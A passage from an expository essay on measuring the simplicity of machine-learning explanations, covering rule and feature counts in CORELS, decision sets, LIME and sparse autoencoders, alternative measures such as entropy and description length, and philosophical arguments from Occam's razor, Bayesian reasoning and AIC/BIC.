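A higher weight therefore makes the search faster as well as the list shorter. Angelino and colleagues measured this on New York police records, with lists that predict whether officers who frisk someone will find a weapon. The times are averages over ten training sets:

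| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to find it and prove it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

The program spends most of its time on the proof. It finishes sooner when λ is high, which gives analysts a reason to choose a high λ that is unrelated to truth, prediction or readers. The lists also varied more from one training set to another when λ was low.

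Some of the checks that shorten the program's search most do not depend on the penalty. Two lists that begin with the same rules in a different order leave the same cases for later rules, so the program keeps only the more accurate beginning. If two applicants have identical features but different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, and the program can count that error in advance. On data about reoffending in Florida, removing this last check made the search more than 180 times slower. Removing the check that looks one rule ahead made it about 13 times slower, and removing the minimum for each rule made it only 1.5 times slower. The program also uses the minimum to avoid collecting candidates that are too rare, but this comparison leaves out that benefit.

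### Decision sets and several counts at once

Because the rules of a decision set can conflict, Lakkaraju and colleagues use an objective that penalizes overlap between rules, along with the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The objective also rewards rules that are correct, cover many of the cases they should, and together describe every class of output. Each term has its own weight, set by the user. In *PyIDS*, which presents a faster version of the program, Filip and Kliegr say these weights let users balance readability against predictive performance.

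Improving one term can worsen another. Some applicants meet the conditions of both the bank's first and second rules. Adding "and has missed at most one payment" to the second rule would remove this overlap but increase the set from five conditions to six. Whether the program adds the condition depends on the weights for overlap and length.

Finding the highest-scoring set exactly is too hard for problems of realistic size, but a good approximation is possible because the score is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. For example, a rule that covers 50 applicants is worth less if other rules already cover 40 of them. For submodular scores, a known search method is guaranteed to find a set with at least two-fifths of the highest possible score.

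That guarantee applies only to scores that cannot be negative, so Lakkaraju and colleagues award points for brevity instead of deducting them for size. A set's points for brevity equal the number of candidate rules minus the number chosen. With 1,000 candidates, a set of eight rules gets 992 points, and a set of 500 rules still gets 500, more than two-fifths of the maximum. The guarantee alone would therefore not prevent a very long set. The evidence that the method produces short ones comes from experiments, in which its sets had up to 62% fewer rules than decision lists from other methods.

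*CGXplain* applies separate penalties for rules and conditions to a surrogate model, so it weighs each extra rule against fidelity to the original model instead of accuracy. The program starts with a small pool of rules and repeatedly searches for a new one whose benefit exceeds its penalty, which is a fixed amount for the rule plus an amount for each condition. On one dataset, a competing method had slightly higher fidelity but used about twenty times as many rules.

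### LIME's limit of K features

LIME explains a single output with a short list of weighted features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It is what Subhash and colleagues call a local surrogate, which imitates the model only near one prediction. To explain why the bank's network declined an applicant, LIME creates many altered versions of the application, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of features to those outputs. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit.

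The objective is

disagreement with the network near this input + penalty

where the penalty is zero if the explanation uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. This is the formula with a threshold and a weight, with c = K and an infinite λ, so it is a hard cap. With K = 3, the explanation of the declined application would show the debt ratio, missed payments and years in the job, and leave out the small weight on savings.

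For the bank's twenty features, a program could test all 1,140 combinations of three. For a text classifier with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and K = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid testing them by using the lasso, a method that penalizes the total size of the weights instead of the number that are nonzero. When this penalty is very high, every weight is zero. As the program lowers it, features enter the sum a few at a time, and the program stops when it has K. It then refits the weights of those K features without the penalty.

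The user sets K, the maximum number of features in an explanation, in advance, and LIME applies the same K to every decision. If the network declined one applicant because of a single missed payment and another because of six features together, a limit of three would leave room for two irrelevant features in the first explanation and omit three relevant ones from the second. A finite weight on the feature count would let the explanation's length vary with the decision.

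### Sparse autoencoders

The activations of a neural network, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output, are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active (above zero) for any given input. Each feature stands for a fixed pattern of activations, and the patterns of the active features should add up to approximately the original activations. Researchers hope that people can recognize what each feature represents.

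The training objective is again an error plus a penalty:

reconstruction error + λ × penalty on the features

Training makes small adjustments in whatever direction lowers the objective. The number of active features, or L0, is the obvious penalty, but it gives no direction for these adjustments because it changes only when a feature reaches zero. Reducing a feature from 0.8 to 0.7, for example, leaves the count the same.

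The usual substitute for the count is L1, the sum of the features' values. L1 falls steadily as a feature shrinks, so training can reduce it gradually. It pushes weak features to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones. Suppose a feature would have the value x without a penalty and has the value z after training. If the error is ½(x − z)² and the penalty is λz, the best value of z is x − λ, or zero if x is below λ. With an L0 penalty of λ for any active feature, the best value is x if ½x² is more than λ, and zero otherwise.

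A hard cap, known as TopK, keeps the K highest values and sets the rest to zero. The table applies all three methods to four features, on the assumption that they do not affect one another:

| Value without a penalty | L1, λ = 0.1 | L0, λ = 0.02 | TopK, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty keeps three features but makes all of them too small, so the reconstruction is too weak. It can also rank explanations differently from a count. One feature at 3.0 receives a larger penalty than ten features at 0.2 each, although the single feature is simpler by count. The autoencoder can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's value and doubling the strength of its pattern. Researchers prevent this by fixing the strength of the patterns or including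 it in the penalty.

TopK needs no penalty term and does not shrink the features it keeps. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) so that they could set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produced it. Like LIME, TopK has the weakness of giving a simple input as many features as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the cap to a whole batch of inputs instead, so some inputs can use more features than the average and others fewer.

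Training can also keep the L0 penalty and approximate the missing direction. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give each feature a threshold, set the feature to zero when it falls below that threshold, and otherwise keep its full value. During training, they treat the jump at the threshold as a short slope, so the program can calculate whether to raise or lower the threshold.

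### Why exact counting is hard

In all these methods, the value of a rule or feature depends on what else is in the explanation, as with the two loan features that are useless separately and perfect together. Evaluating rules or features one at a time can therefore give wrong results, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with size. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, a result cited in *Proper decision trees* (2025). No known method is both exact and fast on every large problem, and finding one would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that lack them.

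Such results describe the worst case, and real data are often easier. CORELS took about 36 seconds to prove its list for the Florida data optimal, after examining 28 million beginnings of lists. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years. They also estimate that CORELS would have needed 13.5 days on the computers of 1984, when CART appeared, which helps explain why greedy methods became standard.

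The shortcuts differ in what they sacrifice:

| Method | Shortcut | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| CART | Chooses one split at a time, then prunes | Any better tree that the greedy stage did not grow |
| SPLIT | Assumes greedy splits near the leaves when choosing the top of the tree | Proof that no better tree exists |
| Adaptive tree search of 2026 | Searches a short list of features | Trees that need a feature outside the list |
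| CORELS | Collects candidate "if" parts in advance | Lists that need an "if" part outside the pool |
| Decision sets | Approximate search | All but two-fifths of the best score, in the worst case |
| LIME | Selects features with the lasso | Certainty that these are the best K features |
| Autoencoder with L1 | Penalizes values instead of the count | The correct strength of the features it keeps |

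The methods also differ in what they return if stopped early. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that exact tree methods based on dynamic programming, which solve a problem by combining solutions to its parts, typically leave an incomplete or lopsided tree when interrupted. That tree can be worse than a greedy one. CORELS usually finds the best list long before its search ends, and an interrupted run still gives a limit on how much better any other list could be.

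The search method therefore affects what the bank can learn from an explanation's length. If CART returns a tree with twenty leaves, the bank cannot tell whether the search missed a smaller tree that is equally accurate. But when CORELS finishes with a list of twenty rules, the bank knows that no shorter list from the same pool is as accurate on the training data.

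## What does a count of rules or features miss?

CORELS can prove that no shorter rule list built from its starting pool of conditions is as accurate, but it measures length by the number of rules, so a rule with one condition counts the same as a rule with six. A different pool could give a different minimum length for the same decisions.

### Length, width and overlap

Suppose the bank compares two sets of five rules that are equally accurate. Each rule has one condition in the first set and six in the second. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, both sets lose 0.02, although a clerk has five conditions to check in the first set and up to 30 in the second. Extra conditions also don't increase the penalty, so a program will add a sixth condition to a rule for even the smallest gain in accuracy.

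*Generating Explainable Rule Sets from Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming* (2021) measures the size of a rule by its number of conditions. It notes that a very long rule is likely to be precise, but may cover few cases and is harder to understand.

Subhash and colleagues list several measures that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues used for their surrogates in 2017. One is the total number of conditions, which is 5 for the first set and 30 for the second. Another is maximum width, the number of conditions in the longest rule, which is 1 for the first set and 6 for the second. Neither measure is enough by itself. Thirty rules with one condition each have the same total as five rules with six each, and a set with one long rule and four short ones can have the same maximum width as a set with five long ones.

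A third measure, feature overlap, counts the features that appear at both levels of a two-level rule, where an outer condition selects a group of applicants and inner conditions decide within the group. If the outer condition is "less than two years in the job" and an inner one is "less than six months in the job", the overlap is one, and the reader has to combine two statements about the same feature. Narayanan and colleagues (2018) use "feature overlap" for the number of repeated terms, and also count the distinct concepts in an explanation, which they call cognitive chunks.

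People also disagree about what counts as a single condition. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) counts each limit on a feature separately, because each needs its own expression in the written rule. "Debts between 20% and 40% of income" therefore counts as two conditions, and "debts at most 40%" as one. Someone who treats a range as one condition would count one in both cases.

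### The same function with different counts

An analyst can lower the count without simplifying anything by writing the same rules differently. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*, give the example of two rules, "if the colour is blue, output A" and "if the colour is red, output A". An analyst can merge them into "if the colour is blue or the colour is red, output A" or "if the colour is in the set {blue, red}, output A". The second merged rule mentions colour once instead of twice, but Sabbatini and Calegari see little difference in readability between the merged rules, because the reader compares the colour with two values in both.

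If a rule may contain "or", the number of rules is a poor measure of simplicity, because several rules can be joined into one. For example, a bank could write "if the applicant has missed two or more payments, or has debts above 40% of income and less than two years in the job, decline; otherwise approve". This counts as one rule plus a default, even though it gives two separate grounds for declining. An analyst can compress any set of rules in this way if it has only two possible outputs and never contradicts itself.

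Some programs also allow conditions of the form "at least M of these N". "Decline if at least four of these nine warning signs are present" is one rule, but expressing it takes 126 ordinary rules, one for each choice of four signs. Sabbatini and Calegari believe that people find M-of-N rules harder to understand, although they did not test this. They see no obvious way to rank a 5-of-9 rule against a 4-of-10 rule.

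They also compared several programs by having them extract rules from a linear regression that predicts the Istanbul stock exchange's return from seven other indices. CART produced six rules, each with a fixed output. A program called CReEPy produced two, but the output of one is a weighted sum of five indices. CReEPy scores better on number of rules, but CART scores better on number of features because its rules mention only two indices, while CReEPy's mention all seven. A third program, GridREx, produced a single rule that matched the regression almost perfectly. GridREx also uses weighted sums as outputs, so this rule is probably little more than the regression itself.

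Sabbatini and Calegari print CART's six rules in two versions that make the same predictions. The first lists every condition on the path to each leaf, including redundant ones such as "above 0.00 and above 0.01", for a total of 16. The second is an ordered list with only six conditions, but readers have to remember which earlier rules did not apply. They want a measure that penalizes both redundant and implicit conditions, which a count of printed conditions cannot do because it leaves out the implicit ones.

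To handle differences in form, Sabbatini and Calegari propose converting trees and lists into unordered rules before counting. They argue that this makes individual rules longer but doesn't change how many there are. That is true only if a condition may negate a whole earlier rule. In the bank's list, the closing "else approve" would then become "at most one missed payment, and not both high debts and a short time in the job". With ordinary conditions, this default takes two rules, which is why the bank's tree has four leaves and its list has two rules and a default. Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that no common notation exists for the different kinds of condition and output.

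### The choice of vocabulary

The count also depends on which features an explanation may mention. Suppose a device has four switches and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any switch changes the output, so a correct rule has to mention all four. Eight of the 16 possible settings have an odd number on, so an unordered rule set needs eight rules with four conditions each, plus a default of 0. If "an odd number of switches are on" is itself a feature, one rule with one condition can replace those eight.

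When λ = 0.005 and c = 1, the rule penalty is 0.035 under the first vocabulary and zero under the second. With ten switches, the first vocabulary would need 512 rules, and the penalty of 2.555 would exceed any possible accuracy.

Rosenfeld would accept the count of one if the intended user understands the new feature as well as they understand the switches. His examples include edges in images and a measure of driving style that helped explain people's use of adaptive cruise control. He is right that some features are better units than others. Nobody would explain a photograph pixel by pixel, and the reader's own concepts are a sensible place to start for choosing them.

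But the count then depends on the reader. An engineer may find "an odd number of switches are on" as clear as "switch 3 is on", while someone else has to work it out. Rosenfeld's rule doesn't adjust the count for features that a reader understands less well, and measuring that understanding would take the kind of user study he hoped to avoid relying on.

Even if the engineer understands the feature, they still have to check all four switches before using the single rule. Counting one feature is reasonable if the explanation is only for reading, but four is closer to the work involved if someone has to follow it by hand.

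A familiar name can hide even more complexity. Suppose the analyst adds a feature called "high-risk applicant", which the bank's network calculates from all twenty inputs. The explanation "if high-risk, decline; otherwise approve" has one rule, one feature and perfect fidelity, but the staff learn nothing from it about how the network decides. They may still feel that they understand the phrase. The analyst could exclude this feature by requiring users to know how a feature is calculated, but that would also exclude Rosenfeld's own example of edges in an image, because few people know how software finds them.

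Logic alone does not determine which features are basic. The four basic features could be "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on", "switch 3 is on" and "an odd number of the four switches are on". Switch 4 is then on exactly when an odd number of these four features are true. The explanation "output 1 if switch 4 is on" now needs eight rules with four conditions each, while "output 1 if an odd number of the four switches are on" needs one rule with one condition.

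Counts of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have the same problem. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, cites Priest, Turney and Kieseppä on how trivial redescriptions can increase or reduce the number of parameters. For example, the parameters 0.25 and 0.73 can be combined into one, 0.2753, by alternating their digits. Sterkenburg also takes an example from Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet there are sets of points of any size on which any given pattern of yes-or-no labels can be reproduced by some value of α. Capacity, which measures how many patterns a whole class of models can fit, doesn't depend on how the models are described, but Sterkenburg argues that any measure of an individual hypothesis's complexity does depend on its description.

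An analyst can still make a fair comparison by fixing the list of permitted features before seeing the candidate explanations. The resulting ranking is valid for that list.

### Uneven weights

For explanations that list weights, a count also does not show how the weight is distributed. Suppose two explanations each use four features. In the first, the features have 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of the total weight. In the second, each feature has 0.25. Both have a count of four, although the first puts almost all its weight on one feature.

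Bhatt and colleagues propose entropy as a measure of this difference in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). Let p_i be the absolute weight of feature i divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Then

entropy = −Σ p_i × log(p_i)

They use natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the two explanations have entropies of about 0.24 and 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it into a number of features, here about 1.2 and 4. The bank's weights for the declined applicant (−0.45, −0.30, −0.15 and +0.02) have an entropy of 1.58 bits, equivalent to about three equally weighted features. The small weight on savings adds little to the entropy, and the analyst did not have to choose a cut-off.

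*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) apply this measure to lists of the k most important features, on the grounds that even a short list is easier to understand if some features clearly stand out. The value of k varies with the input, which makes scores harder to compare between inputs, because the maximum is 2 bits for a list of four features and 3 bits for a list of eight.

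Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal, even though "these four features matter equally" is easy to say and remember. It also ignores whether a feature pushed towards "approve" or "decline". Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient, but are unsure whether it matches how people think of complexity.

The usual alternative is to ignore weights below a cut-off, which is simpler but arbitrary. Raising the bank's cut-off from 0.05 to 0.2 would reduce the count from three features to two. If the weights multiply raw values, the count also depends on the unit of measurement. A weight of −0.45 on debts as a fraction of income has the same effect as −0.0045 on debts as a percentage, but a cut-off of 0.05 would keep the first and drop the second. Researchers testing whether the features in an explanation really affect the model must also choose which features to treat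 as important. Some avoid this choice by averaging results over many cut-offs.

### Correlated features

A count is also less clear when features carry the same information. Suppose the bank's network also receives monthly repayments as a share of income, which closely follow the debt ratio. An explanation may then divide the weight of −0.45 equally between the two. This raises the count by one and the entropy from 1.58 to 2.07 bits, although the reader learns almost nothing new. Duplication can also lower the count when there is a cut-off. If two near-duplicates have weights of 0.04 each, a cut-off of 0.05 removes both, but it would keep a single feature with their combined weight of 0.08.

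Sometimes one feature implies another. Anyone who has missed three payments has also missed two, so a rule that requires both has a useless condition. *ESC-Rules* (2022) adds a penalty for such pairs. During training, each feature belongs to a rule to a degree between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the smaller of the two degrees, summed over all pairs and rules. A pair with degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 adds 0.8, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 adds only 0.1. The program takes the implications from a formal classification of interventions that change people's behaviour. It also has a similar penalty for features that contradict each other.

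This correction works for logical implications but not for features that are only correlated, where it is unclear even whether the penalty should go up or down. A near-duplicate feature could get a larger penalty because the explanation hardly needs it, or a smaller one because someone who understands the debt ratio will quickly understand the repayment ratio too.

### Effective complexity and SHAP Length

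Nguyen and Martínez (2020) base their count on the model's behaviour. As Subhash and colleagues present it, effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that someone must keep for the model's output to stay close to the original:

effective complexity = smallest k for which the expected loss with the top k features fixed is below ε

The top k features stay fixed while the others vary as they normally would given those fixed values, and ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the network's output for an applicant changes by 0.15 on average when only the debt ratio is fixed, by 0.06 when missed payments are fixed too, and by 0.02 when years in the job are added. With ε = 0.05, the effective complexity is three.

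The tolerance applies to the model's output, which makes it easier to interpret than a cut-off on weights. The choice of tolerance still affects the count, since ε = 0.1 would give two features instead of three. The calculation also requires many runs of the model and an estimate of how the features vary together. It only partly solves the problem of correlated features, because it leaves out near-duplicates only if they rank below the last necessary feature.

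In *Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations*, Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt (2022) score a model by the complexity of its SHAP explanations. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, using a game theory method for sharing a payoff among players. Their two measures, SHAP Length and SHAP Interaction Length, work for any type of model, so they can be used to compare a decision tree with a neural network, which has no rules or leaves to count. Mariotti and colleagues report that the results are consistent with measures designed for particular types of model.

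Entropy, effective complexity and measures based on SHAP values all describe how much each feature matters. They don't measure the shape of the relationship between a feature and the output, which can be complicated even when only one feature matters. If a model uses only income, and approves loans in 50 separate income bands but declines them in between, entropy would be zero and effective complexity one, but ordinary rules would need one rule for each band.

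### Counting bits

Description length can account for rules, conditions and features together. It is the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed code. For the bank's twenty features, a simple code could work as follows:

- Each condition names one of 20 features (log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits), says "above" or "below" (1 bit), gives one of 16 permitted values (4 bits) and indicates whether another condition follows (1 bit), for a total of 10.3 bits.
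- Each rule gives its output (1 bit) and indicates whether another rule follows (1 bit).
- The default gives its output (1 bit).

The total is therefore

description length = 10.3 × conditions + 2 × rules + 1

The bank's rule list has three conditions and two rules besides the default, so its description length is 31 + 4 + 1 = 36 bits. Five rules of one condition each take 63 bits, and five rules of six conditions each take 321, although the rule count is the same. Using this code is equivalent to penalizing both rules and conditions, with the penalty for a condition about five times that for a rule.

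The bit counts depend on the code. Allowing 256 values instead of 16 would add 4 bits to every condition. If the network had 1,020 inputs instead of 20, naming a feature would take 10 bits instead of 4.3, and the bank's list would grow from 36 to 53 bits even though the printed rules were the same. Bits may also be a poor measure of reading effort, since this code uses as many bits to name a familiar feature as it does to name an obscure one.

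The four switches show how far each measure depends on vocabulary. The last row uses the same code, with on or off in place of the direction and the value:

| Measure | Four switches as features | "An odd number is on" as a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, without the default | 8 | 1 |
| Conditions | 32 | 1 |
| Features | 4 | 1 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective complexity | 4 | 1 |
| Description length | 145 bits | 7 bits |

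Entropy is 2 bits in the first column because the four switches play identical roles and so should receive equal weights. SHAP values change in the same way, from four equal values to a single value. Effective complexity is four because the output remains a 50:50 guess until all four switches are fixed.

Description length has the advantage that it can include the bits needed to define a new feature. The 7-bit figure applies only if the reader already knows what "an odd number is on" means. Defining it with the original eight rules would take about 145 more bits, so the new feature would save nothing unless the explanation used it repeatedly. But a code with a built-in phrase for "an odd number of" could define the feature in a few bits, so description length still depends on the choice of code, much as a count depends on the choice of vocabulary.

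Including a dictionary that translates one code into another limits the effect of the choice of code. The lengths of a description in two general-purpose codes then differ by at most the length of the dictionary. This difference hardly matters for a very long description, but a dictionary may well be longer than an explanation with five rules.

### Why people still count rules and features

Plain counts have practical advantages over these alternatives. Anyone can check a count by reading the explanation, without access to the model, a method for assigning weights or an agreed code. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that automatic measures in general save the time and cost of experiments with people, and a count is about the easiest automatic measure to compute. A fixed penalty per rule also suits search programs such as CORELS, which uses it to discard rule lists early.

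The alternatives also require judgement, because someone must choose a tolerance for effective complexity, a code for description length, and the features for both. If every rule has two conditions, the bank's code gives a description length of about 22.6 bits per rule plus 1 bit, so it ranks explanations in the same order as a count of rules. The count becomes misleading when the rules differ in length, form or vocabulary.

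## Can Occam's razor justify a penalty on rules and features?

Rosenfeld defends his penalty partly by arguing that the world is orderly and that relatively simple rules can capture it. This supports a penalty only when combined with some version of Occam's razor. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, divides the subject into three problems: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why the difference should affect what we believe, and how much it should count against other considerations. For a penalty on rules, these become what to count, why to penalize it, and how large to make λ. An argument that justifies a penalty but not its size shows at most that λ should be above zero.

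### Fewer things or shorter statements

The best-known form of the razor is that entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing a theory posits, from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of its basic principles. The two can conflict, as they did when astronomers posited the planet Neptune, before anyone had observed it, to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. They gave up some parsimony but kept the theory elegant, because they didn't have to complicate the laws of motion.

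A count of rules measures elegance, since a set of three rules and a set of twenty may posit the same applicants, debts and payments and differ only in length. A count of features looks more like a measure of parsimony, but an explanation that leaves out savings implies at most that savings make no difference to the output, not that applicants have none.

Whether it implies even that depends on how one reads the omission. Sober (2026) distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial" in *Ockham's Razor*. Under the razor of silence, one accepts A and takes no position on B; under the razor of denial, one also rejects B. Silence needs no special principle, because A can't be less probable than A and B together. If there is an 80% chance that missed payments affect repayment, the chance that both missed payments and savings affect it is at most 80%. But this gives no reason to think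 that savings are irrelevant.

The bank's three rules and their default decide every application without using savings. Anyone who takes them as a complete account of who repays is therefore denying that savings matter, not just leaving the question open. So a feature penalty justified on the ground that simpler explanations are more likely to be true needs the razor of denial, which does not follow from the laws of probability.

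The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes believing the simpler theory from merely adopting it as a working theory. Adopting it this way is easier to justify. A bank could sensibly start with three rules because they are quick to test, without believing they are right.

### Is the simpler explanation more likely to be true?

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defended the bolder version in 1997. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true, and that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for ...". An a priori principle is one we can know without observation.

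Occam's razor applies only when other things are equal, which here means that two sets of rules are equally accurate. It therefore does not apply to sets A and C, since A has 3 rules and 93% accuracy and C has 20 rules and 97%. On 1,000 applications, the smallest nonzero difference in accuracy is 0.001, and sets of one to twenty rules differ by at most 19 rules. A weight below 0.001 / 19, or about 0.00005, would therefore only break ties. The weight in Rosenfeld's example, 0.005, is about a hundred times as large.

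The principle is also hard to defend to anyone who doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an a priori defence of simplicity can be difficult to distinguish from no defence.

A small example illustrates the doubter's point. Three yes-or-no features divide applicants into eight kinds. If all applicants of a kind behave alike, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of repayment. Suppose the bank has seen seven of the eight kinds, and applicants repaid exactly when they had no missed payments. Two patterns remain, one in which the eighth kind follows the same rule and one in which it is an exception. If all 256 patterns were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, although the one with the exception takes more rules to state.

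Results known as no-free-lunch theorems generalize this example. In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos used them to argue against the claim that when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one is likely to predict better. According to Sterkenburg, Domingos argued that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

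To prefer the rule without the exception, the bank has to assume that orderly patterns are more common than disorderly ones. Rosenfeld makes this assumption, and it is reasonable for many subjects, but it is too general to justify a particular count. A pattern that is orderly when described with one set of features may be disorderly when described with another, and a world that can be described with twenty rules is also orderly.

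The history of science gives mixed evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over why areas separated by natural barriers have different species. Darwin and Wallace thought that species had migrated across the barriers and then evolved separately. Rival theories posited ancient land bridges or, in Croizat's version of the 1950s, movements of the Earth's crust that later created the barriers. The case is a fair test of parsimony because the rivals had more entities and no clear advantage on the evidence at the time. Geologists have since established that the continents move, as Croizat had proposed.

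In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler equations have a higher prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone has seen the data. Jeffreys later gave the formula 2⁻ᵏ for this probability, where k increases with the order and degree of the equation and the size of its coefficients.

Karl Popper objected that giving simple equations a higher probability breaks the laws of probability, because they are special cases of complex ones. The same objection applies to rules. If some list of at most three rules is correct, then some list of at most twenty rules is correct, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. One reply is to compare claims that don't overlap, such as "three rules are enough" and "at least twenty rules are needed". That removes the contradiction, but it is still an assumption that short lists are more probable.

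According to Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parsimony has no general justification and is reasonable only where facts about the subject make it so. A bank might have such facts, for example, if a few factors had predicted repayment well in its earlier loans. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) examines four accounts of why parsimony helps in empirical science. He finds that none extends naturally to two well-known arguments in philosophy, one for the view that everything is physical and the other against the existence of abstract objects such as numbers. This is a reason to check each new use of parsimony separately.

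### The Bayesian razor

Another argument relies on the fact that a flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over many possible results, which leaves little for each one. The argument does not require simple hypotheses to be more probable at the start.

In the example with eight kinds of applicant, one hypothesis is that repayment depends only on missed payments. It allows four patterns: everyone repays, nobody does, only those with missed payments do, or only those without. The other is that repayment may depend on all three features in any way, which allows all 256 patterns. If each hypothesis gives equal probability to every pattern it allows, a pattern that both allow has a probability of 1/4 under the first and 1/256 under the second.

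Suppose the bank observes all eight kinds, and only those without missed payments repay. This result is 64 times as probable under the narrow hypothesis as under the other. If the bank gave the two hypotheses equal probability beforehand, it should now give the narrow one 64/65, or about 98%. An exception in even one kind would have refuted the narrow hypothesis.

The size of the advantage depends on how the flexible hypothesis divides its probability. If it gave half of its probability to the four patterns above, each would have a probability of 1/8, and the narrow hypothesis's advantage would be only 2 to 1.

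A more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to hypotheses with adjustable parameters. Two finished lists of rules have none, so if they fit the past applications equally well, the data are equally probable under both, however long the lists are. Any preference for the shorter list must then come from the prior probabilities.

One natural choice of prior produces a penalty on rules. Suppose each position in a list can hold any of 100 possible rules, and the analyst gives every length the same total probability, divided equally among the lists of that length. Each added rule then makes a particular list 100 times less probable before the data are seen. Suppose also that the correct list predicts each applicant's outcome with a probability of 0.95. Correcting one past decision then multiplies the probability of the data by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and correcting two multiplies it by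 361. An extra rule must therefore correct at least two decisions to outweigh the factor of 100.

The number of decisions an extra rule has to correct stays at two, however many applications the bank has seen. But at λ = 0.005, that number rises with the number of applications, and with 100,000 applications it is more than 500.

### Fewer parameters and better predictions

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a penalty designed to improve prediction rather than to find the truth. It applies to families of models with adjustable parameters, such as all straight lines or all parabolas. A family with more parameters can always fit the past data at least as well, but part of the improvement comes from overfitting, which is fitting accidents in the data. Malcolm Forster and Sober brought Akaike's work into the philosophical debate in 1994.

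The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selects the family with the highest value of

(log L) / n − k / n

Here L is the probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to the data, k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. On average, each parameter makes the fit to past data about one unit of log L better than the fit to new data will be, so the formula subtracts one unit for each parameter.

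Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants repaid, and the analyst considers splitting them by savings into two groups of 500, with repayment rates of 72% and 68%. Using two repayment rates instead of one adds a parameter and raises log L by 0.95. This is slightly less than one, so the split makes AIC worse. With 10,000 applicants and the same percentages, log L rises by 9.5 and the split improves AIC.

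The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) has a larger penalty, k × log(n) / 2n. An extra parameter must raise log L by 3.5 with 1,000 applicants and by 4.6 with 10,000, so BIC leads to the same choices as AIC in this example. When the two criteria disagree, Forster and Sober see no real conflict, because AIC may be the best choice for predictive accuracy and BIC for finding the model that is probably true. Thomas Kuhn, by contrast, thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

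Neither formula applies directly to a count of rules. A program that learns rules may try hundreds of features and cut-offs before choosing a split, and the best of hundreds of useless splits will often look useful by chance. AIC penalizes the extra repayment rate but not this search. AIC also measures fit by log L instead of accuracy. Dividing applicants by savings would not change accuracy, because most people in both groups repay and the bank would approve them all either way. Under Rosenfeld's formula, the split therefore lowers the score at any weight above zero, once the number of rules is above the threshold.

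Counting parameters also doesn't capture everything scientists mean by simplicity. When Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants, the ratio of dominant to recessive traits averaged 2.98 to 1, and he took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. Each ratio is a single number, so counting parameters can't explain why he preferred 3 to 1. Similarly, a rule-count or feature-count penalty is the same for a rule about debts above 40% of income as for one about debts above 39.7%.

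### Learning guarantees for small classes

Statistical learning theory provides a justification that also covers the search. It deals with how far a program's error on past cases can differ from its true error, its error rate on all cases of the same type.

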